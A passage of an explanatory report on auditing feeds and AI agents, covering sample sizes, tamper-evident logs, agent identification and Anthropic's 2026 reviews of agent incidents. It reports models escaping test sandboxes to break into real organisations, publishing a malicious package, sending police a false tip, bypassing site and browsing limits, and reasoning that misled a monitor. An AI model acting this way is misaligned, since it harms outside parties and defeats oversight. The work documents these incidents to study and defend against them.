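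The trials also provide little evidence about how authors respond when a platform hides their posts. Nextdoor randomly chose which readers would have posts hidden from them, so offensive authors in both the treatment and control groups lost part of their audience. Grüning and Katsaros suggest that filtering fails to change behaviour because nobody learns about it. They cite a Facebook study in which removing comments and notifying the author led to fewer similar comments later, while silent filtering did not. Their explanation is plausible, but to test it a platform would have to hide posts by randomly chosen authors and notify only half of those authors.

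Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data. It checked the paper for factual accuracy and confidential information, but the researchers controlled the analysis and could publish whatever they found. Even on these terms, the platform decides which experiments take place, and a platform with something to hide is unlikely to offer one.

### How many checks a test needs

Testers often find no misbehavior and then have to decide how much that means. If a system misbehaves in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean checks, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate of misbehavior is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a fault that affects one case in 10,000 with that confidence takes about 30,000 clean checks.

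Comparing two groups requires a different formula. If the rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of observations needed in each group is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose a platform shows a type of post to 10% of one group and 8% of another. To detect this difference, a tester needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 observations per group. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none.

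| What the tester wants to establish | Independent checks needed |
|---|---|
| The fault rate is below 1% | 300, all clean |
| The fault rate is below 0.1% | 3,000, all clean |
| The fault rate is below 0.01% | 30,000, all clean |
| An exposure rate of 10% differs from 8% | 3,200 per group |
| An exposure rate of 10% differs from 9% | 13,500 per group |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work.

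The figure of 3,200 assumes independent observations. Fifty posts from one account's feed resemble one another, so they carry less information than one post from each of fifty accounts. With *m* observations per account and a correlation of *r* between them, the tester has to multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 50 posts per account and a correlation of only 0.05, that factor is 3.45, which raises the 3,200 observations to about 11,000, or some 220 accounts in each group.

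### Half a million readings from 67 accounts

A July 2026 audit of TikTok shows how badly a test can go wrong when it ignores this. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok gives one side of a political dispute a smaller audience. They chose 67 accounts that took a position on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. For most of April 2026 they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, which produced 556,946 readings. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

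When the researchers treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, they found a gap between the two sides that would have a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ if political stance made no difference. But a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so the 173,050 readings on the three topics held about as much information as 960 separate videos, and those videos came from a few dozen accounts. When the researchers calculated a single figure for each account, the gap disappeared.

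They then tested the two methods by shuffling the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real effect. The account-level method still reported a difference in 4% of the shuffles, about the rate expected by chance, while the hourly method reported one in 95%.

The sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one and posted mostly in Arabic. The researchers usually began tracking pro-Palestinian videos within an hour of publication, but pro-Israeli videos only after about five days. Each difference could distort a comparison of views per follower.

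The audit does not rule out that TikTok limits the reach of some political videos. It had only 31 accounts for the Trump comparison, 25 for Israel and Palestine, and 11 for immigration, and the immigration sample was too small to support any conclusion. If reach did not depend on stance, an account picked at random from one side would have a larger reach than one picked from the other side about half the time. The Trump and Israel-Palestine comparisons can rule out that the pro-Trump or pro-Israeli account has the larger reach in more than about 75% of such pairs, but they cannot rule out 70%. The audit would also miss a policy that reduced the reach of all political videos equally, because it only compared the sides with each other.

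The one clear difference the same method found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than opposing videos. This suggests that their audiences were more enthusiastic, and it shows that the method could detect a large effect.

### Why falling view counts mislead people

Ibrahim and Girmay cite a representative US survey of how users came to suspect a shadow ban. The most common evidence was a drop in engagement (44%), and 42% had checked from a second account.

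View counts also fall by chance. Suppose luck alone determines how popular each of a creator's posts is. Four posts can come in 24 different orders of popularity, and in one of those orders each post does worse than the one before. Someone who posts every day will therefore see about one such run a month. A drop is especially likely after a success. If a post is the best of a creator's last ten, the next one will do worse about 91% of the time, even if the platform has changed nothing.

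A second account can reveal removal from search, as in Mekić's case, but it is a poor test for demotion in a feed because two accounts see different feeds anyway. A creator who suspects that a certain word triggers demotion could toss a coin before each post to decide whether to use it, then compare view counts with and without the word after several dozen posts. View counts vary so much that only a large effect would stand out, so creators may be right to suspect demotion, as Mekić was about search, even if this test doesn't show it.

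### When a system recognises its tester

Volkswagen's software recognised a laboratory from only a few signs, and a platform has many signs by which to recognise test accounts, which are new and often connect through rented internet addresses. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers rented 100 residential internet addresses, matched each account's language and time zone to its supposed US home, and logged in as rarely as possible. Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses and created their accounts gradually.

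Platforms also have good reasons to look for fake accounts, since propagandists and spammers use them too. TikTok banned five test accounts during the repeat audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy the bans came so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit. After a ban, the tester at least knows that the platform has noticed something. But if a platform recognised a test account and showed it a cleaner feed, the tester would see nothing unusual and report that feed as normal.

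Unannounced tests make it harder to design a system that behaves well only when it is tested. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that, after the Volkswagen case, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers it would add checks for similar software to its tests. The agency did not tell them what the checks would be. In 2017, the European Union began to require emissions tests on the road. A regulator testing a feed could vary the devices, times and behaviour of its accounts, and wait until after the test to reveal which accounts it had used. The more closely these accounts resemble those of ordinary users, the more users a platform would have to treat well to pass.

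Data from real users offers stronger protection. A donated history can cover months before the person volunteered, when the platform could not have known that anyone would examine it. Researchers lose this advantage if they recruit people and then have them install a browser extension, which a website may be able to detect.

The third safeguard is to compare the researchers' records of the test with the platform's internal records. After the repeat audit, the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok under the GDPR. The viewing histories matched their own records almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through TikTok's website, so the cause was probably the website rather than bot detection. Without this check, the researchers might have concluded that likes have little influence,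 when TikTok may never have registered them.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding simulated users to official platform audits, where auditors already have access to internal systems. An auditor could look up these test accounts in the platform's log to see whether the software had flagged them as suspicious or ranked their feeds by different rules from those used for ordinary users. The auditor could also compare the posts a test account saved with those listed in the log. A mismatch would expose an error in the log that the platform's records alone would not have revealed.

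## Recording what an AI agent did

An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Testers can study a feed by creating more accounts and trying again, but this works poorly for an agent, which may do a particular thing only once and can act differently on a second run with the same instructions. Investigators therefore depend on the *transcript*, the full record of one run: its instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

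### What changes with agents

Engineers can decide in advance what to log when software has a fixed set of actions. Lane-keeping software can only steer, for example, and a broker's routing program can only pick a destination. An AI agent has no fixed set of actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's agents read descriptions of the available tools and combine them as they go. The paper cites a study that counted 177,436 tools for agents in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

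An agent's authority also passes between several parties. A person gives a task to a company's agent, which may start sub-agents that call tools run by other companies, so each organisation may hold only part of the record. Stock orders pass between firms in a similar way, but US brokers and exchanges all report them to one database in one format, and no equivalent exists for agents.

The people affected may have no relationship with anyone in this chain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that browser agents work on websites whose owners may have no dealings with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms. People whose personal data appears on those websites are one step further removed from the developer.

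Even an agent's own user may see little of what it does. Staufer and colleagues reviewed public documents on 30 leading agents and found that ten showed users a detailed record of actions along with the model's reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

### Five conditions for a usable record

Suppose a customer asks her insurer for a copy of a medical claim. The insurer's AI agent looks up her record, gets an email address from an outside contact service, and sends the claim to a stranger with a similar name. The stranger reports the mistake the next day, but the customer has no ordinary way to notice it.

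*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet to support a defensible verdict on such a case.

A log entry that reads "email tool used, 14:03" shows that an agent acted, but an investigator also needs the recipient and the attachment to reconstruct what happened. Nian and colleagues call the ability to reconstruct actions from a log *action recoverability*. They measure coverage of actions and preservation of detail separately, because a log can score high on one and low on the other. If a log records all 20 of an agent's important actions but keeps only one of the five details needed for each, it covers 100% of the actions and preserves 20% of the detail.

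A log that contains only the email that went out doesn't show what happened before it was sent. A filter may have blocked the agent's first draft and a member of staff approved a corrected version, or the agent may have kept rewording the draft until the filter let it through. *Lifecycle coverage* means that the record includes the retries, approvals and handovers around an action. It helps to mark where each stage starts and ends, because otherwise a missing approval could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval.

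*Policy checkability* means that a computer can work out from the record whether the agent broke a rule, such as "emails with health data need prior approval". This covers only rules that a computer can apply mechanically. Nian and colleagues leave rules that require judgement, such as a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer, as an open problem.

Someone has to answer for the mistake, and working out who (*responsibility attribution*) requires a record of every step from the tool back to the person or company that set the task. The wrong address came from the contact service, but a sub-agent may have chosen that service, and the insurer decided which services its agents could use. If the log contains only the sub-agent's last call, the insurer may fix the wrong component.

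Finally, the investigator must be able to trust the record, a condition Nian and colleagues call *evidence integrity*. If the insurer can secretly edit the log after the complaint arrives, the investigator can't rely on it, even if it meets the other four conditions.

### How one missing field defeats a log

Suppose the insurer also has a rule that emails with health data may go only to the address in the customer's file. To check it, a computer needs three fields for every email: the recipient's address, the address on file, and whether the email contained health data. If the log's designers left out the last field, the computer cannot tell which emails broke the rule. Logging more emails or recording more precise times would not fix this.

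Nian and colleagues show that if a field required by a rule is missing from every log entry that could help decide whether the rule was followed, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". This follows because the decision depends on every field the rule requires.

They concede that the result is not deep, but it matters a lot in practice because many rules can depend on the same field. If five of the insurer's twelve rules depend on whether an email contained health data, leaving out that field makes all five impossible to check, and the share of rules that can be checked falls from 100% to 58%.

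The US crash recorder has the same defect: however often it takes samples, no required field shows whether software braked.

The result applies only to fields needed to check the rule. If the log shows that staff approved every email, the insurer followed the approval rule, whatever the emails contained. A detail missing from the log can also survive elsewhere, as when the stranger still has the email, with its address and attachment. But an insurer that relies on strangers to keep its evidence will often have none. It is safer to write the rules first, then design the log to record the fields needed to check them.

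### What the measurements show

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of measurements, all from tools they built themselves.

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of which the scanner rated as critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They reason that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but they did not measure how good the six projects' logs were.

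The count may also include many false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, the scanner classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw intentionally gives its extensions wide access.

The second measurement is of the delay added by Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis also writes a signed record. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, and for 99% of calls it was less than about 23 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an operator can hardly argue that logging would slow its agent down.

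The 8.3 milliseconds do not include the time a person needs to approve a call, or the work of storing, protecting and reading the records. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would be interrupted needlessly about 12 times. Aegis records which component made a call but not the full chain behind it, so its records would not show who was responsible for the insurer's mistake.

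The third measurement tested what investigators can recover when logs are missing. The researchers hid a statistical pattern in each agent's text, then used it to identify which agent wrote it. With four to six agents, they attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent's name, they identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time. Investigators also cannot use the pattern to recover a missing record of an approval.

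Nobody has yet shown that a record can meet all five conditions in one working system. Nian and colleagues tested each part separately and did not examine commercial agents.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A *tamper-evident log* is an event log built so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes or deletions. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

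Each entry in the log includes the code of the entry before it. The code of entry *i* is therefore

*h*ᵢ = *H*(contentᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *H* is the hash function. Here is the insurer's log as a chain of three entries, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Code of the previous entry | Its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01, looked up the customer's claim | None | 7c1e |
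| 2 | 14:02, no human approval | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:03, sent the claim by email | a94b | 52d0 |

Suppose the insurer wants to hide the lack of approval and changes entry 2 to "approved by a manager". The new text gives a new code, say e386, but entry 3 still contains the old code, a94b. Anyone who recalculates the code for entry 2 will find that it doesn't match the one in entry 3.

But an insurer that holds the whole chain can fix the mismatch. It replaces a94b with e386 in entry 3, which changes entry 3's own code from 52d0 to, say, 1f77. Every code now matches, so the false history passes the same check as the true one. An ordinary laptop could do this for a million entries in seconds.

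The repair fails if someone outside the insurer has a copy of the latest code. If the insurer's system automatically sends that code, 52d0, to an outside auditor at 14:04, the auditor has a code that depends on all three entries without having seen any of them. When the insurer later produces a chain that ends in 1f77, the auditor can tell that someone has changed it.

A digital signature can do the same job, depending on who signs. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an independent time-stamping service signs 52d0, the insurer cannot forge that service's signature on 1f77. But if the insurer signs its own log, it can also sign the rebuilt chain. Its signature helps only if someone outside kept the original, because two signed versions of one entry prove that the insurer changed its record. Nian and colleagues give signed logs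 the highest of their four integrity levels, but anyone assessing a log should find out who holds the key before accepting that grade.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these defences on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They altered the log at ten positions. Checking the chain alone exposed every edit except the one to the final entry, which it missed because no later entry contained that entry's code. This check also missed forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. The researchers detected every fork by comparing the versions with codes they had published earlier on a blockchain.

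Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one code for every 100 actions would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions. At one action per second, an operator would have at most 100 seconds to rewrite the latest entries before their code became public. A time-stamping service could replace a blockchain, and the researchers accept that it may be cheaper and simpler if both sides agree on one in advance, though they did not test this.

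None of these methods can show that a log is complete or was true when written. If the agent sends an email by a route the recorder does not cover, the log will have no entry for it. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the mail server's password only to the recorder, so that the agent has to send its email through the recorder. UN Regulation 157 applies the same principle by barring a car from driving itself while its logging system is not working. Investigators can also compare the agent's log with the mail provider's, much as regulators compare two brokers' reports of the same order.

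### Letting websites recognise an agent

A log helps only people who know whose log to request. The stranger could see that the email came from the insurer, but a website's operator often cannot tell whether a visitor was a person or an agent, let alone whose agent it was.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed *agent identifiers*, marks on an agent's messages or requests that show an agent took part. A designer has to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or just shows that some agent was involved. The mark can also link to an "agent card" that lists, for example, the agent's developer, operator, permissions and goal. A regulator who received reports of a scam could use the card to find the operator and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

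At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven had stable, published technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six used settings that made them look like ordinary visitors using Chrome. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Signing has since become the main candidate for a standard. In the method that *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes, the company behind an agent keeps a secret key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. The agent signs each request, and the site that receives it fetches the public key and checks the signature. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, but few carried a signature by the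 end of that month.

The draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) states that a valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised what it did. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't even show that an AI model was involved, since an ordinary script can use the same identity.

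If a website keeps signed requests as evidence, their value depends on what the signature covers. The draft lets an agent sign just the name of the site it is visiting. That signature doesn't prove which page the agent opened or what it wrote there, and anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a code computed from the content it sends, but the draft doesn't require this.

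Signing is also voluntary, so it does little against an operator that wants to hide. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on it. Bot detection from Cloudflare, which protects many websites, caught one of the seven. The researchers' own software recognised all seven by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. For example, some pasted whole sentences at once, while others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. The human comparison group was just 56 students, and the method may not work for long because developers could make their agents behave more like people.

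Better identification of agents can also expose their users. Cloudflare complains that websites see the agent but never the person behind it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a site can now use a coded user ID to act against one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. That is fairer to the other users, but a stable code could also let a site link one person's visits. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, held a session on tracing agents' actions at its November 2026 meeting. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why we want to identify agents at all, and what it means for the people they act for. A code for each run would usually be enough for handling complaints. The website could quote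 it to the operator, which would look up the user only if it had a reason to.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set different rules. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

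The Act's logging duties depend on what an AI system is used for, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk. The Act also lists setting health insurance prices as high-risk, but not sending out copies of claims, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's agent.

Six months may also be too short. If a criminal used the customer's medical details eight months after the email, the insurer could already have deleted the log. High-frequency traders in the EU must keep their order records for five years.

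The Act prescribes the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems largely choose their own fields, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and still leave out a field that a rule depends on. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article also does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

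An international group of experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 published a more detailed, non-binding consensus that sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under the principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They should also let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records coherent.

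The principle lets the insurer and its staff inspect the agent's work, but it does less for the customer, who was not using the agent.

### The privacy cost of complete transcripts

The most complete record of the insurer's mistake would contain the customer's medical claim, the stranger's address, and every other file the agent opened while looking for them. Keeping that record would create a second copy of the leaked data. The insurer would also have to keep similar transcripts of thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong.

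Any log of what software does can also record what its users do, and Chan and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as agents take over people's errands. Because the agents' traffic passes through a few companies, those companies or governments could monitor it more easily than they could monitor people acting for themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records an investigator can see and in how much detail. For example, a researcher might get only totals, while an investigator who gave a compelling reason could see the full record of a specific run.

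Encryption can enforce such limits. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the chain contains only codes and basic facts such as the time and the tool. The full content is stored elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each action. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives only those three keys. The protection is weaker if a court orders the operator to hand over the master key for a batch, because that key unlocks every action in it.

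Separate storage also lets an operator delete content by destroying its key, which leaves the chain intact. Erasing an entry from the chain itself would stop the later codes from matching. The operator also has to destroy the batch's master key, or re-encrypt what it wants to keep, because otherwise it could recreate the deleted key. Whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the circumstances, including whether the remaining facts still identify a person.

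Experts disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. The Singapore experts want developers to log it when they can use it to reconstruct a decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, can reveal private or commercial information, and may be covered by a provider's ban on logging. Their approach would usually be enough in the insurer's case, since the tool calls show where the wrong address came from and whether anyone approved the email. Reasoning matters more if the insurer suspects that the agent evaded the filter on purpose. Full transcripts can also reveal incidents that nobody had written a rule for.

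The insurer can avoid keeping everything by logging the answers its rules depend on. Instead of the medical claim, the permanent log could contain "health data: yes" and "address matches file: no". Those two fields are enough to show that the email broke the rule. But if the software that fills them in is wrong, the log will be wrong too, so the insurer would still need some full transcripts to check it against. One workable division would be:

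| Part of the record | How long to keep it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, tool, run code, approval, type of data, result of each check | Several years, in a tamper-evident chain | The operator's auditors and the regulator |
| Recipients, attachments and other details of each call | As long as people can still bring claims, with a separate key for each action | An investigator with a stated reason |
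| Full transcripts, including reasoning | A few weeks, longer for a random sample and for suspected incidents | A small team whose own access is logged |

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown which privacy protections leave a record good enough for an audit. An operator can test its setup by staging a few misdirected emails with invented customers, then giving an auditor only the permanent log and counting how many of the emails the auditor finds.

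## Searching agents' records for harm and notifying those affected

A large AI developer produces far more transcripts than its staff could read, and almost all of them are harmless. The best-documented attempt to find the harmful ones and tell the people affected is a series of reviews that Anthropic carried out between July and October 2026.

### Three break-ins, and one the search missed

Developers test how well their models can hack by having them break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings.

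The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four of the runs, Claude attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The earliest incidents dated from April.

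Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on Monday 27 July and reached two. Neither had noticed anything. An organisation that keeps its own computer logs can evidently be as unaware of an AI's actions as the author of a demoted post.

The search also missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose quickly. It discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

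The January transcript was never in the set under review, so no reviewer had a chance to assess it. An operator can guard against such gaps by using billing or computing records to count the runs it started, then checking that count against the number of transcripts it searched. The gap came to light when Anthropic had to prepare its records for an outsider, which suggests that preparing for outside review can help expose missing records.

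### The arithmetic of false alarms

Anthropic then ran a second, much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its hacking-test team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training exercises and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

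An AI reviewer makes mistakes, and with so many transcripts even a low error rate creates a lot of work. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have to read 9,200 transcripts to find seven runs, or about 1,300 for each one. At ten minutes per transcript, that would take about 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person.

The table shows how the reading time depends on the reviewer's error rate, and how much the first stage saves:

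| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | Reviewer sees 9.2 million | Reviewer sees all 481 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92,000 flags, 15,300 hours | 4.81 million flags, 802,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 flags, 1,500 hours | 481,000 flags, 80,200 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 flags, 150 hours | 48,100 flags, 8,000 hours |

Ten minutes per transcript is optimistic, because the runs that did harm lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and two of them contained around 2,000 actions each. A person can judge such a transcript in ten minutes only if the AI reviewer points to the suspicious passage. If each one took an hour, the 9,200 transcripts would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

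People who read thousands of false alarms also start to expect the next one to be false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from a related task, checking the exercises used to train models. Automated monitors flagged some exercises as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An operator could also require a second person to confirm a random share of dismissals.

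Reading a random sample of the records would take less work than reading them all. Before July, Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation transcripts, some time after the tests. Sampling works for common faults, such as wrong demotions on a platform, but not for rare ones. A 10% sample would have had about a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven harmful runs, and about a one in 2,900 chance of including a run from each of the four incidents.

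### What a scan can miss

The second scan found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it missed no others. A scan that overlooks 53% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The known incidents were also probably easier to find than unknown ones, since the people who designed the scan had already read them.

A stronger test would be to plant transcripts of staged harm among the real ones, without telling the people who run the scan. If the scan found all 300 of 300 planted transcripts, the 3/*n* rule would put its miss rate below about 1%, at least for harm that resembles the staged cases.

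Anthropic's first stage also relied on the unusual fact that most of the agents in these tests should not have been online. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, by contrast, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Filtering for web addresses would not have separated those nine runs from the other 34.

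The same goes for most agents that companies sell, since they are built to browse the web. For them, a better first filter would select actions that change something for an outsider, such as sending a message, submitting a form, creating an account, publishing a file or deleting a record. The insurer whose agent emailed a claim to a stranger could start with all the emails its agents sent and ignore the far more numerous runs in which an agent only looked something up.

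### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Claude submitted the site's form, saying that it might know something about one of the murders.

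Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about it. When they searched their records, they found that the website had marked the tip as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

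Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. Anthropic therefore told the police within 19 days of finding out. It also discovered the tip after 9 September, when it published the results of its search through 481 million transcripts. That search was for break-ins as serious as the ones already known, so a false statement on a public form could have gone through it without being flagged.

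The police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026).

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour that the company had found. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency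 and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of what happened, but in Philadelphia the outcome depended on a spam filter blocking the tip. If the tip had got through, a detective might have spent days on it, and anyone it pointed to would have had no way of knowing that it came from a machine. When an operator grades such an incident, it should consider what would have happened if luck had not stopped it.

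Anthropic left the organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but they don't account for the organisations' users. In the break-in that took four runs, Claude downloaded the email addresses of a company's users and apparently deleted one person's account. Anthropic notified the company, but that notice didn't reach everyone Claude affected, because the users will find out only if the company tells them.

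In the Philadelphia case, the police had held the evidence since July and could find it as soon as they knew to look. A notice to a stranger should therefore give the time, the page or account involved, and exactly what the agent sent, took or changed, so that the recipient can find the event in its own records. It should also explain how to undo the change and whom to contact. Anthropic gave the registry that had hosted the software package the technical traces it needed to search its records in this way.

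### Whether to believe the transcript

Investigators also have to decide how much of a transcript to believe. The tool calls and their results record what happened, but the written reasoning is the model's own account of why it acted, which can be wrong.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude had written that it believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

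Two experiments on the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 published the software package, led to this change. In the first, the researchers showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly recognised only three of them, about 1%, during the run.

Next, the researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the preceding text to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then let the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been going ahead because it believed the target wasn't real, the second share should have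 fallen as the first rose.

The written reasoning still mattered, though. When the researchers inserted a line plainly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. An edited transcript can't fully reproduce the original situation, so these results are better evidence about this one run than about models in general.

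Asking the model afterwards is no more dependable. Researchers paused the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company and asked the model whether it was authorised to attack. It answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, it answered every time that it was not authorised.

#### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

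This matters for scanning because the AI reviewers read the reasoning too. Anthropic tested whether the monitor it used on internal agents, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the break-ins. In the Opus 4.7 case it flagged about half of the actions during the attack. For the other two it did much better on one kind of evidence than the other:

| Incident | Monitor reads reasoning and actions | Monitor reads actions only |
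|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes the package | Flags about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Flags about 50% of actions |
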